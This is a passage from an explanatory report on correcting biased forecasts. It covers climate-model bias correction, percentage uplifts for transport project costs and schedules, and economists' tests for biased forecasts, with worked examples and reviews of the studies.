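Adding 2 degrees to every year of a temperature projection is a trend-preserving correction, because it leaves the simulated warming unchanged. The equivalent for rainfall is to multiply every year by the same factor, which keeps the percentage change. Ordinary quantile mapping generally alters the trend. If a model's daily temperatures vary too little around the average, quantile mapping increases their departures from it. Suppose it makes every departure 50% larger. If all the simulated days then become 2 degrees warmer, the corrected days become 3 degrees warmer, as long as they stay within the range of the past data.

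The extra degree of warming has little justification, because the stretch came from differences between individual days, which are a poor guide to how the climate will respond to decades of rising greenhouse gases. *Towards Process-Informed Bias Correction Of Climate Change Simulations* (2017) argues that bias correction can produce implausible climate change signals and can't overcome major errors in a model. If a model warms too little because it handles clouds badly, no statistical adjustment of its past averages and daily variations can recover the missing warming, because they don't contain it.

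Preserving the simulated trend makes sense only if that trend is credible, and sometimes it isn't. *Systematic climate model biases in the large-scale pattern of recent sea-surface temperature* compares observed trends for 1979–2020 with many runs from each of 16 models.

Over the four decades compared, the eastern equatorial Pacific cooled slightly and the Southern Ocean cooled, while the models generally show both warming. Natural swings could account for part of the mismatch over so short a period. But if the simulated trend is wrong, a trend-preserving correction will correct the starting temperature of these seas and still project warming when they should cool.

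A correction that preserves the trend of a single simulation also preserves the random swings in that trend. *A Temporal Stochastic Bias Correction using a Machine Learning Attention model* (2024) corrects daily maximum temperatures in Abuja and Tokyo for 1989–2008 with a method that need not preserve the trend. Runs of the same climate model that differed only in their starting conditions had different trends over those 20 years, and many didn't match the observed trend.

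There can be physical reasons to change a trend. Shah and colleagues cite 2012 work by Boberg and Christensen, which found that models with systematic biases in warm, dry climates probably exaggerate the extra warming of such regions. In that case the present bias does contain information about the trend. But interpreting it required understanding how heat and dryness reinforce each other, which a correction fitted to one town's temperatures wouldn't include.

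### Methods built for a changing bias

Some researchers have designed corrections that allow for a changing climate. Grillakis, Koutroulis and colleagues (2016), in *Addressing the assumption of stationarity in statistical bias correction of temperature*, split a simulated temperature series into a stationary part and a changing part, correct only the stationary part, and then add the simulated change back. In projections from five regional models, this preserved the long-term signal in the averages and the extremes, which is not evidence that the signal is right. The journal did not accept the paper for further review after discussion.

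A similar method, a variant of quantile mapping called CDF-t, first estimates the town's future temperature distribution. Suppose 80 percent of the model's future days are below 30 degrees, and 80 percent of its past days were below 26. If 70 percent of the observed past days were below 26, the method estimates that 70 percent of the town's future days will be below 30. It then maps the model's future days onto this estimated distribution, so the model's 4-degree warming carries over.

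*Should We Use Quantile-Mapping-Based Methods in a Climate Change Context?* (2025) compares ordinary quantile mapping with CDF-t in a pseudo-reality test. It treats a detailed simulation of Europe under very high emissions as the truth and averages it onto a much coarser grid to create the model that needs correcting. The two methods performed about equally well over the training period, 1981–2010, but had diverged by 2071–2100. For October temperatures in that later period, ordinary quantile mapping put the threshold for the hottest 2 percent of days about 2.5 degrees too low, while CDF-t's typical error was close to zero. This was partly because the ordinary method had no past values to map the hottest future days to, so it capped them at the highest temperature of the training period.

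The test favours methods that follow the model's trend, because the "model" was a blurred copy of the "truth" and its trend was right by construction. It used only one regional simulation. Three of the four researchers worked for a company, The Climate Data Factory, and had already used a version of CDF-t to produce published climate datasets. The result is still good evidence against ordinary quantile mapping in a strongly warming climate, since the method failed even with the right trend. The test doesn't show how CDF-t would perform with a model whose trend is wrong. In the experiment by Bonnet and colleagues, which also used CDF-t, most of the remaining error came from differences in warming between the corrected run and the run that served as the truth.

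Another approach is to correct the model while it runs, before its errors spread through the simulation. *A temporary solution that might have to last*, an account by one of the researchers involved, reports that many large-scale biases stay fairly constant even under very strong climate change, and that the method worked in tests that treated another model's simulated world as the truth. Maraun's averages are consistent with these results.

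Some corrections also adjust the relationship between variables, such as the tendency of hot days to be dry. This gives a bias more ways to change. Shah and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of such methods and warned that those fitted to historical correlations may fail in a future climate. They also found that improving the statistics often didn't improve estimates of river flow, although it clearly helped crop models.

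A correction need not adopt every change that a model simulates. *Should multivariate bias corrections of climate simulations account for changes* tests this for the correlation between daily temperature and rainfall in Europe. In 40 runs of one model, assuming a constant correlation gave smaller errors up to 2060, and adopting the simulated changes helped only after that. Across 11 runs from an international comparison of climate models, assuming a constant correlation did better up to 2100. Leaving the correlation uncorrected was worst. When several runs were available, using their average change worked best, because averaging cancels much of the noise in individual runs.

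## Do percentage uplifts repair cost and schedule forecasts for large projects?

Large building projects usually cost more than budgeted, but the size of the overrun is harder to predict than its direction. A city planning its first tram line has no past tram forecasts of its own from which to estimate a correction, and unlike a climate scientist, it can't run a simulation and treat the result as the truth. It can instead use the errors in other cities' tram forecasts. The British government began correcting forecasts for large transport projects this way in 2004.

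The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg collected the data behind that decision. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) gives average cost overruns, with inflation removed, of 44.7 percent for rail, 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20.4 percent for roads. Each overrun is the excess of actual cost over forecast cost, as a percentage of the forecast, so these averages measure percentage bias. Flyvbjerg found no improvement over the 70 years for which he had data. Forecasters who apply an uplift, a percentage added to an estimate based on past projects, assume that this bias will continue and that it is proportional to the budget.

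### From past overruns to a budget

Planners call the method reference class forecasting. It grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1979 that people making plans concentrate on the details of their own case (the inside view) and neglect how similar cases turned out (the outside view). Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members gave estimates of 18 to 30 months to finish. One of them, an expert in curriculum development, then recalled that about 40 percent of comparable teams had given up and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

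For a construction budget, the method has three steps:

1. Choose a reference class, a set of past projects similar enough to the new one to supply its error distribution.
2. Calculate each project's overrun and put the overruns in order. This gives the share of projects that stayed within any given percentage.
3. Ask the funder what risk of overrun is acceptable, and read off the matching percentage. If the funder accepts a 20 percent risk, the uplift is the overrun that 80 percent of past projects did not exceed.

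Flyvbjerg (2004) applied these steps for the UK Department for Transport in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*. He compared the final cost of each of 252 European and North American projects with its budget at the time of the decision to build.

| Type of project | Past projects (British) | Uplift for 50% certainty | Uplift for 80% certainty | Uplift for 90% certainty |
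|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 (128) | 15% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail | 46 (3) | 40% | 57% | 68% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 (4) | 23% | 55% | 83% |

Suppose planners estimate that a new motorway will cost £100 million. The budget becomes £115 million if the funder accepts an even chance of overspending, or £132 million if the funder wants 80 percent certainty of not overspending.

A bias correction would add the average overrun, which is not quite what either the 50 percent or the 80 percent uplift does. The 50 percent uplift is large enough to cover the overrun on half of past projects, and the 80 percent uplift covers it on 80 percent of them. Flyvbjerg recommended the 50 percent uplift for funders with many projects, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others. But a few very large overruns pull the average above the middle value. His average overrun for roads in 2006 was about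 20 percent, so a funder who added 15 percent to every road budget would still overspend by about 5 percent of the original estimates. The 80 percent uplift is deliberately higher than the average, as insurance for a funder with only one project and no spare money.

### The 2020 revision

The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) revised these figures using much more data. The department commissioned it from Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy whose database includes Flyvbjerg's data. The table compares the uplifts at the full business case, the last stage before the decision to build.

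| Type of project | Past projects, 2004 | Past projects, 2020 | 50% uplift, 2004 | 50% uplift, 2020 | 80% uplift, 2004 | 80% uplift, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 977 | 15% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Rail | 46 | 355 | 40% | 19% | 57% | 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 117 | 23% | 20% | 55% | 62% |

The rail uplift for a 50 percent chance of overrun fell by about half, from 40 percent to 19 percent, the median overrun in the new data. If a planner had added the old 40 percent to a £100 million rail estimate and the line had then overrun by 19 percent, the corrected forecast would have been £21 million too high and the raw one £19 million too low. These errors are almost the same size, so the correction would not have made the forecast more accurate for a typical project.

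The fall most likely happened because the projects in the class changed and 46 of them had only a rough estimate to begin with. It doesn't show that rail planners became more realistic. The new class includes 69 Asian rail projects, which the old one left out by design, and none of its rail projects dates from after 2011. The Oxford team also removed contingency allowances from the estimates, whereas Flyvbjerg didn't know how much contingency his budgets contained. Removing contingency makes overruns look larger, so this difference can't explain the fall.

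The update also added schedule uplifts, for which Flyvbjerg had lacked data in 2004. Half of 133 rail projects overran their planned time by 20 percent or less, and 80 percent of them by 61 percent or less. A five-year rail project therefore needs one extra year in its schedule for a 50 percent chance of finishing on time, and about three for an 80 percent chance. The corresponding uplifts for roads are 11 and 57 percent.

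British transport projects go through a strategic outline case, an outline case and a full business case. For rail, the average overrun falls across these stages from 56 to 33 to 30 percent, and the 80 percent uplift falls from 121 to 77 to 60 percent, but the 50 percent uplift is 19 percent at every stage. The Oxford team suggests that planners anchor on their first figure and barely adjust it, so a typical project's forecast is as far off at the end of planning as at the beginning. Only a minority of projects go through the large changes of scope that produce extreme overruns.

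There is reason to doubt these early-stage figures. For roads, rail, bridges and tunnels, buildings and rolling stock, the 80 percent uplift is exactly 17 points higher at the outline case than at the full business case, and exactly 61 points higher at the strategic outline case. Five separate samples would be unlikely to produce the same two differences. The researchers probably estimated one adjustment for each stage and applied it to every type of project. If so, the constant middle value is a single finding repeated in the table, and the project types do not independently confirm it.

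De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) checked the update for the department in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*. They noticed that several values for different stages in the accompanying spreadsheet were identical to 13 decimal places. Their earlier data on British rail projects also suggested that the middle value changes between stages, although the estimates they compared were not all of the same kind.

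Overall, De Reyck and colleagues judged the analysis rigorous, but the data were confidential, so they couldn't repeat it. They had several objections:

- **The middle value is the wrong basis for contingency.** A funder who adds 19 percent to every rail budget will run out of money if the average overrun is 30. They recommended using the average.
- **The averages leave out the extremes.** The Oxford team dropped the highest and lowest 5 percent of overruns before averaging. Disasters are part of what an uplift should cover, so this may make the uplifts too small.
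- **The projects are mostly large.** Nine in ten projects in the records of Network Rail, which runs Britain's railways, cost less than £7 million. The new rail figures are for construction above that size.

The last objection concerns the assumption that bias is proportional to the budget. The Oxford team found no link between a project's budget and its percentage overrun, which supports using a percentage, but that finding comes mostly from large projects.

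### Were forecasts with uplifts more accurate?

The obvious test of uplifts is to compare budgets that included them with the projects' final costs. De Reyck and colleagues asked for a check of this kind, using predictions and final costs since 2004. They also asked for a test on projects that the researchers had not used to calculate the uplifts, but the update contains neither.

In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 articles and found substantial support for the method, but they too call for more research on whether projects finish within their uplifted budgets. The reviewers come from both sides of the argument, as Cantarelli has published with Flyvbjerg and her co-author Jeffrey Pinto has criticised the method.

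Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. The Oxford team cites two studies of British offshore wind farms as evidence that the method makes projects more likely to finish on time and on budget. The first concluded that a 15 percent larger budget and a 30 percent longer schedule would make success much more likely. Any larger budget is easier to meet, even one that is far too large, so that finding doesn't show that the forecast was accurate.

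Bayram and Al-Jibouri ran a better test on 420 building projects in Turkey. They calculated uplifts from three-quarters of the projects and applied them to the rest. The uplifted forecasts were more accurate overall, although the size of the gain depended on the error measure. In a companion study, the method gave the most accurate forecasts before the design stage, while other methods, including a simple regression, did better afterwards. These results are sound evidence that building projects in one country share a bias large enough to correct. But the original forecasts had no uplifts, so the studies can't show how planners and contractors behave once they know an uplift is coming.

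Batselier and Vanhoucke found that reference class forecasting predicted the cost of construction projects better than two standard techniques, Monte Carlo simulation (which simulates a project's risks many times with random values) and extrapolation from spending so far. It did better only when the reference class closely resembled the project, and it did best with projects from the same company. The Oxford team says the study covered 56 projects, but Cantarelli and colleagues say it covered one, so it is hard to know how much to rely on it.

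Few studies have examined the method in use, and their results are mixed. Park compared 107 British and American projects and found that British forecasts made with reference classes were more accurate than American ones made with Monte Carlo simulation, but other differences between the two countries could explain the gap. Themsen followed a Danish public project costing billions of kroner and found no improvement in its cost estimates.

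Fridgeirsson examined 110 transport projects in Iceland and saw no urgent need for percentage uplifts, because the road authority's forecasts were already fairly accurate. This fits the rule that a small bias isn't worth correcting when the estimate of that bias is noisy.

A more accurate forecast can also lead to worse decisions. Jenkins and colleagues studied 57 hydropower dams that the World Bank financed. Reference class forecasts would have screened out some dams that lost money, but also some that were worth building, and the method didn't improve the economic performance of the dams as a group. Applying one uplift to all dams raises the expected cost of good and bad ones by the same percentage.

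There is fairly good evidence that adding past overruns to old estimates would have brought them closer to the final costs, at least for some types of construction, but very little evidence that forecasts improved after a government adopted the practice.

### Which past projects are similar enough?

A planner has to choose which class of past projects to use, and that choice can matter more than the rest of the calculation. A weather service selecting past forecasts for its training period only has to pick the station, season and model version.

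The uplift for a guided bus scheme depends on whether it is classed as road or rail. Flyvbjerg had too few data on guided buses for the 2004 guidance, so he advised treating those with rubber wheels as roads and those on tracks as rail. For 80 percent certainty of staying within budget, a scheme estimated at £100 million needs £132 million as a road and £157 million as a railway. He warned that letting planners choose the category would allow optimism back in.

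A small reference class resembles the project more closely but gives a noisier distribution. In a study of 52 projects, Servranckx and colleagues found that matching on more characteristics made forecasts more accurate but left fewer cases and less reliable results. In 2004 Flyvbjerg suggested using at least 10 projects. The 2020 update sets the minimum at 20, so the 18 British rail projects are too few for a class of their own. There are 202 British road projects, and four statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether their overruns differ from those abroad. The Oxford team recommended a separate British class for roads. Its uplift at 80 percent certainty is 37 percent, compared with 47 percent for the international class.

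Statistical tests can't settle which types of project to pool when samples are small. The Oxford team pooled bridges with tunnels because it found no significant difference between them. De Reyck and colleagues replied that small samples can hide a large difference, and that the two types looked quite different in how far their traffic fell short of forecasts.

Some critics go further and say that very large projects are too unusual to belong to any reference class. Supporters of the method answer that planners nearly always believe their project is unique, and that this belief contributes to their optimism. Flyvbjerg accepts that a class is harder to find for unfamiliar technology, and that past cases can't supply outcomes more extreme than any so far. But he points out that most projects are new only to the place building them. A city's first tram line, for example, has many precedents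 elsewhere. For a first fusion power plant, which has no precedents, Brown and colleagues propose using other projects of similar novelty and complexity, which again makes the choice of class a matter of judgement.

Researchers have proposed ways to reduce the judgement involved, such as measuring how similar past projects are to the new one or giving more weight to the most similar ones. Cantarelli and colleagues consider these methods promising but say that few studies have tested them.

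### Missing projects and hidden causes

Flyvbjerg used every project for which he could find reliable data, so his sample was not random. In 2004 he reasoned that managers with bad records would be less willing to release their figures, and that well-documented projects are probably better managed. He concluded that the true overruns were larger and that his uplifts were "on the low side".

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui criticized the data in 2018, partly because they considered the sample unrepresentative. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that they had acknowledged this from the start, that the gaps in the data made their estimates cautious, and that larger samples had confirmed the original results. The 2020 figures only partly support this reply. The 80 percent uplift for roads rose, but the 50 percent uplift for rail halved.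 A larger sample can also still miss projects that have no available data.

The two sides also disagreed about where to start measuring overruns. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui wanted to measure from the contract price, which is set later and usually gives a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure from the budget at the decision to build, because they want to know whether the people who approved a project were well informed. Both are legitimate, but an uplift is valid only for the kind of estimate it was derived from. If planners add it to an estimate that already allows for risk, they may count the same risk twice.

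Another criticism is that an average overrun doesn't show what caused the overruns. Love and colleagues attribute most overruns to complexity, uncertainty and the limits of forecasting, and note that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. Pinto objects that uplifts smooth over effects without explaining them. An uplift can correct a forecast without explaining the error, but knowing the causes would help forecasters judge how long the bias will last.

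Flyvbjerg points out that forecasts did not improve over 70 years. If poor data or poor methods caused the overruns, he argues, the errors should average about zero and shrink as methods improve, and they have done neither. This is good evidence that the bias was stable, but weaker evidence that people caused it. Unexpected ground conditions and new safety rules raise costs more often than they lower them, so even careful estimators could underestimate costs on average if they budget for everything going to plan. The 70-year record also comes from a period when almost nobody applied uplifts.

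### Honest optimism and deliberate underestimation

Flyvbjerg separates two human causes of low estimates. Optimism bias is an honest mistake, in which planners believe their own figures. In strategic misrepresentation, promoters deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits so that their project wins approval instead of a competitor's. He expects optimism to explain more of the error where political pressure is low, and misrepresentation more where it is high.

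Optimism and misrepresentation look the same in the data, because either can produce a budget that is 20 percent too low. Cantarelli and colleagues criticise Batselier and Vanhoucke for attributing errors to misrepresentation without evidence, after finding no sign of optimism in the projects they studied.

Flyvbjerg's interviews for the 2004 guidance suggest that the boundary is also unclear in practice. English local authorities applied for funding to the national government, which paid for most large schemes, so they had good reason to present a project favourably and little reason to worry about an overrun. Most interviewees blamed routine more than intent to cheat.

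An uplift can correct the forecasts of an honest optimist who doesn't know about it and so keeps making the same mistake. A promoter who wants a low figure can cancel the uplift by submitting a lower one. Suppose a road will cost £115 million, and its promoter submits £100 million because that is the most the funder will approve. A 15 percent uplift corrects the budget to £115 million. The next promoter with such a road knows about the uplift and submits £87 million, which the uplift raises to £100 million, again £15 million too low. If analysts add this road to the reference class, they record a 32 percent overrun on the promoter's figure. A promoter who expects a 32 percent uplift will submit £76 million.

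Cantarelli and colleagues cite several studies that warn of this, but none of the evidence they describe measures how often it happens. A percentage uplift can carry over the promoter's optimism or misrepresentation, because it multiplies the figure the promoter supplied. Flyvbjerg claimed in 2006 that the outside view bypasses both by going straight to past outcomes. That is true of the curriculum expert, who answered seven to ten years without using the team's estimate.

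Uplifts can also cause problems when planners are honest. Flyvbjerg warned in 2004 that project teams tend to spend whatever budget is available. If a team can draw on the uplift, it has less reason to control costs, and the final cost may rise to meet the corrected forecast. The forecast would then look accurate only because the project had become more expensive.

The remedies for misrepresentation therefore mostly change incentives. Flyvbjerg recommended making local authorities pay part of any overrun and having independent appraisers examine the estimates. Cantarelli and colleagues suggest separating the team that applies the uplift from the team that makes the estimate. A funder could also compare the promoter's figure with what similar roads have cost per mile, which would expose a promoter who had submitted £87 million for a £115 million road. Flyvbjerg proposed this comparison for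 a different purpose, to let planners prove that their estimate already allowed for risk and deserved a smaller uplift.

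## What do economists' tests for biased forecasts show, and does correcting the bias help?

Economic forecasters have left a longer record than project planners. Every quarter since 1968, a survey now called the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) has collected predictions of US inflation, output and other figures, and official statistics supply the outcomes within months. Economists have used this record mainly to study whether people form expectations rationally. A forecaster who uses everything she knows should not be able to predict her own errors, so a pattern in past errors suggests that she neglected some of that knowledge. The pattern also seems to offer a way to correct the next forecast.

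### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

The standard test carries the names of Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), who wrote *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*. Economists fit the regression

outcome = α + β × forecast + u

where u is the remaining error. It is the same equation that a weather service fits when the model's own temperature is the only input. The forecasts pass if α is 0 and β is 1, give or take sampling error.

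Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2006), in *Do Macro Variables, Asset Markets, or Surveys Forecast Inflation Better?*, regressed actual inflation on SPF forecasts of US consumer price inflation over the coming year, made between 1981 and 2002. They found an intercept (α) of 1.321 and a slope (β) of 0.482. On the fitted line, inflation averaged about 3.7 percent after a forecast of 5 percent and about 2.3 percent after a forecast of 2 percent. Forecasts above about 2.55 percent therefore tended to be too high, and lower ones too low.

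Failing this test does not prove that the forecasts were biased on average. The average error is α + (β − 1) × the average forecast, so if these forecasts had averaged 2.55 percent, the bias would have been zero even though both coefficients were wrong. Holden and Peel (1990), in *On Testing for Unbiasedness and Efficiency of Forecasts*, made this point formally. An α of 0 and a β of 1 are sufficient for unbiasedness but not necessary. The test that now carries their names, which Cook (2016) presents to economics students alongside the plain average error, drops the forecast from the regression:

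error = a + u

Here a is the bias, and the test compares it with its standard error, as in the example of the five test scores. The test can't detect a forecaster whose high forecasts are too high and whose low forecasts are too low by the same amount. It also can't detect a bias that changes sign, because a bias of +2 in the first half of a record and −2 in the second half averages zero.

Both tests also need to account for overlapping forecast periods. A year-ahead forecast made every quarter shares three of its four quarters with the next one, so a single surprise affects several forecast errors. Ang and colleagues widened their standard errors for this reason.

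### Tests on revisions

Forecasters often predict the same outcome several times as it approaches. *Rational Expectations and Fixed Event Forecasts*, a Bank of England paper on UK inflation, explains why the revisions are informative. The error in today's forecast equals the sum of all later revisions, counting the last step to the outcome as one of them. If nobody can predict the error, nobody should be able to predict the revisions either. The test that Nordhaus (1987) set out in *Forecasting Efficiency* is

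latest revision = c + λ × previous revision + u

and λ should be zero. A positive λ means that forecasters take in news gradually, so one upward revision makes another more likely. Nordhaus studied macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts and found positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes its policymakers' projections every quarter. In December 2020, their median projection for 2022 inflation, measured by the price index for personal consumption, was 1.9 percent. The next eight projections were 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.6, 4.3, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.6 percent. If each revision had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of eight rises in a row would have been 1 in 256. The year 2022 was exceptional, so this example illustrates repeated revisions in one direction but doesn't show how common they are.

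Nordhaus's test doesn't require the outcome, but it can't detect a constant bias. A forecaster whose forecasts stay 2 points too low until the final figure arrives, and whose revisions are otherwise sound, will pass.

The fourth test connects errors to revisions. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, regress the error of the average forecast in a survey on its latest revision:

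error = c + K × latest revision + u

A positive K means that the average forecast moved in the right direction but not far enough. This can happen even if every forecaster is sensible. Suppose news arrives that should raise an inflation forecast from 2 to 4 percent, but only half the forecasters have updated by the time of the survey. The average forecast rises to 3 percent, a revision of +1 point, and the expected error is also +1 point, so K is 1. If a share s of forecasters has not updated, K is s/(1 − s).

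Coibion and Gorodnichenko find strong evidence of such slow adjustment in US and international surveys. They attribute it to limited information rather than irrationality. Fuhrer found that individual respondents in three surveys underreact to news, which is harder to explain by averaging alone. Other researchers find that individuals revise too much. The regression on average forecasts can't distinguish limited information from individual underreaction, because either can produce the same K.

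For correcting a forecast, how quickly forecasters adjust matters more than the psychology behind their errors. In *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?* (2008), Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated that the average forecast error takes six months to a year to halve after an economic shock. A single shock can therefore produce a run of errors in one direction that fades without any correction.

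### When a one-sided error is deliberate

All four tests assume that a 2-point miss is equally bad in either direction. Patton and Timmermann point out that unbiasedness is a property of the best forecast under squared error, and that almost all empirical work has tested for such properties. Under other ways of penalizing errors, the best forecast can be biased.

Suppose an official who predicts inflation too low faces three times as much criticism per point as one who predicts it too high. Raising her forecast slightly reduces the criticism by 3 units if the outcome is higher than the forecast and increases it by 1 unit if the outcome is lower. To minimize the criticism she expects, she should raise the forecast until the outcome has a 25 percent chance of being higher. By the same logic, the 80 percent uplift for a tram budget is right for a funder who minds a pound of overspending four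 times as much as a pound left over.

A forecaster who loses more by forecasting too low than too high will tend to forecast high, and a test will report a bias. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, show that even small departures from symmetric losses can mislead the standard tests, which therefore have little power to distinguish such a forecaster from an irrational one. They propose methods that test for rationality and estimate the losses together. The share of outcomes above the forecast isn't enough to show irrationality, because any share fits some ratio of losses. A 25 percent share, for example, fits a forecaster for whom forecasting too low is three times as bad as forecasting too high. The useful evidence is whether, after allowing for that ratio, errors still depend on something the forecaster knew, such as her latest revision.

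How a reader should use a deliberately high forecast depends on how they weigh overestimates against underestimates. A reader who weighs them as the official does should use the forecast unchanged. One who minds both equally should remove the bias, and one who minds overestimates more should lower the forecast further.

Correcting the bias by a fixed number of points, however, can go wrong when uncertainty changes. If the outcome follows a normal distribution around the official's best guess with standard deviation σ, she adds 0.67σ to that guess. Her bias is −0.67 points when σ is 1 point and about −1.35 when a crisis raises σ to 2 points, although her motives are the same. How she weighs forecasting too high against forecasting too low may also change. Wang and Lee (2014), in *Asymmetric loss in the Greenbook and the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, estimated this weighting from the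 forecasts of Federal Reserve staff and the SPF over a moving window of years, and found that both the degree and the direction of the asymmetry varied over time.

### Did correction improve later forecasts?

A fair trial estimates the correction only from earlier errors, applies it to the next forecast, and repeats this through the record.

Ang and colleagues corrected inflation forecasts from the SPF, the Livingston survey of economists, and the University of Michigan's survey of households. Each quarter they re-estimated α and β from the data so far and corrected the newest forecast of inflation over the coming year. They also tried separate coefficients for times when inflation was above its two-year average. They scored the results for 1985–2002 and 1995–2002.

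For headline consumer price inflation, both corrections made all three surveys less accurate. The one notable exception was inflation in personal consumption prices, a different index that the surveys hadn't asked about. Ang and colleagues conclude that the biases were sometimes statistically significant but small relative to the total error. The raw SPF forecasts had a typical error of about 0.9 points.

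The short training period probably contributed. In late 1985 only about 14 SPF forecasts in their data had known outcomes, and the earliest dated from the steep fall in inflation in the early 1980s, which the surveys had not anticipated. Earlier data might not have helped, though. *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983), which analysed the surveys from 1968 onwards, reports a strong tendency to underestimate inflation. From 1981 to 2002 the SPF mostly overestimated it, so a correction learned in the 1970s would have raised forecasts that were mostly too high already.

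Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, had more success. They averaged the SPF forecasters' predictions for 14 economic variables, one to four quarters ahead, and corrected the average with the same two-number regression. They started with 30 forecasts and added each new outcome as it arrived, which left 74 to 77 forecasts per series for scoring. As a safeguard, they used the Schwarz criterion, which adopts the correction only if it fits the past well enough to justify estimating two extra numbers.

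With this safeguard, correction lowered the error for nearly half of the series, including consumer prices, nominal output growth, unemployment and the interest rate on short-term government debt. For the others, correction generally did not improve on the plain average. In simulations where the forecasts needed no correction, correcting anyway raised the average squared error by 1 to 5 percent, and the safeguard removed nearly all of this increase. Capistrán and Timmermann did not test whether the gains on real data were statistically significant.

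The two studies disagree about SPF forecasts of consumer prices. Capistrán and Timmermann trained their method on at least 30 forecasts before scoring any, used a later scoring period and allowed the method to leave forecasts uncorrected. Each of these differences would favour correction, but we can't tell from the studies which one mattered.

A broader check came from Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*. They collected the regressions that economists had used to show predictable errors, including regressions on revisions, and tried to predict errors that had not yet occurred. Farmer (2023), in *Discussion of "A Comprehensive Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation"*, writes the resulting correction as

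corrected forecast = survey forecast + predicted error

where the predicted error comes from a regression on information available at the time. Most of the regressions did poorly. They appeared unstable, and a forecaster using them would not have improved her forecasts. In a talk on this work, *Forecast Error Prediction* (2023), Eva and Winkler compare the result with research on the stock market, where patterns that predicted past returns would not have helped an investor make a profit.

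The clearest exception was the average error in interest-rate forecasts, which did carry over to later forecasts. Capistrán and Timmermann also found that correcting forecasts of an interest rate improved them, so two studies support a correction there, although both use surveys from overlapping years. US interest rates fell for most of the four decades after 1981. Forecasters who expected rates to return to earlier levels would have repeatedly forecast too high, and adjusting for their average past error would have corrected that while the decline lasted.

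### Adding the latest error to the next forecast

Economists who run statistical models of the economy often adjust the output by hand. One common adjustment, the intercept correction, adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. This is equivalent to the decaying average that weather services use, with α, the weight on the latest error, set to 1.

Clements and Hendry (1996) justify the practice on the grounds that economic relationships sometimes shift suddenly. A model fitted to earlier data will then miss in the same direction until someone refits it. They find that intercept corrections can improve such forecasts, but may reduce the bias only by increasing the variance of the errors.

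Suppose a model's errors have a random part with variance 1, and a shift adds a bias of 3 points. The corrected forecast's error then has two random parts, its own and the one carried over from the previous error.

| Stage | Expected squared error, raw | Expected squared error, latest error added |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 1 | 2 |
| First forecast after the shift | 10 | 11 |
| Each later forecast while the bias lasts | 10 | 2 |
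| First forecast after the bias ends | 1 | 11 |

The correction doubles the average squared error in calm times but cuts it by four-fifths during a lasting shift. If the bias lasts for m forecasts, the correction reduces total squared error by 8m − 19 on average, counting through the first forecast after the bias ends. It therefore helps only if the bias affects at least three forecasts in a row. A larger shift doesn't lower that minimum. With only two biased forecasts, the bias the correction removes from the second is offset by the bias it adds to the first forecast after the shift ends, and the extra random error makes the total worse.

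Forecasters can also rebuild the model. *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2008) compares intercept correction with updating the estimates and with differencing, which means modelling the change in a variable instead of its level. After a one-time jump in the level, a model of changes makes one large error and then forecasts from the new level.

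When a trend changes, the forecast errors can keep growing. If successive errors are +1, +2, +3 and +4, adding the latest error to the next forecast still leaves it 1 point too low each time. In *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry treat growing errors in one direction as the sign that a trend has changed. They use intercept corrections at first, then replace them with an estimate of the new trend.

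### Inflation forecasts after 2020

The Federal Reserve's inflation projections show what happens when a run of errors is large and short. The table gives the policymakers' median projection each December for the next year's inflation, measured from fourth quarter to fourth quarter. The outcomes are the first official estimates, which later revisions changed by a few tenths of a point. Because the current year's inflation is nearly known by mid-December, a forecaster could have calculated almost the same correction at the time.

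| Year | Projection made the previous December (%) | Outcome (%) | Error | Projection plus latest error (%) | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.9 | 1.2 | −0.7 | | |
| 2021 | 1.8 | 5.5 | +3.7 | 1.1 | +4.4 |
| 2022 | 2.6 | 5.5 | +2.9 | 6.3 | −0.8 |
| 2023 | 3.1 | 2.7 | −0.4 | 6.0 | −3.3 |
| 2024 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 2.0 | +0.4 |

The correction removed most of the error for 2022 but created an equally large one for 2023. By the break-even condition, adding 2.9 points in December 2022 would have helped only if the next error had been above about +1.45, and it was −0.4. Over 2021–2024, the average squared error was 5.6 for the raw projections and 7.8 for the corrected ones. Adding half of the latest error would have given 5.2, but that improvement on the raw projections is far too small to be meaningful over four years.

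A forecaster could not have known from past errors alone that December 2022 was the time to stop correcting. In December 2021 policymakers expected inflation to fall from 5.3 percent to 2.6 percent within a year, and a year later they expected a similar fall, from 5.6 percent to 3.1 percent. The first projection was badly wrong and the second was nearly right. To tell the two cases apart, a forecaster needed a view about the causes of inflation, including how quickly supply disruptions would ease and how much higher interest rates would bring it down.

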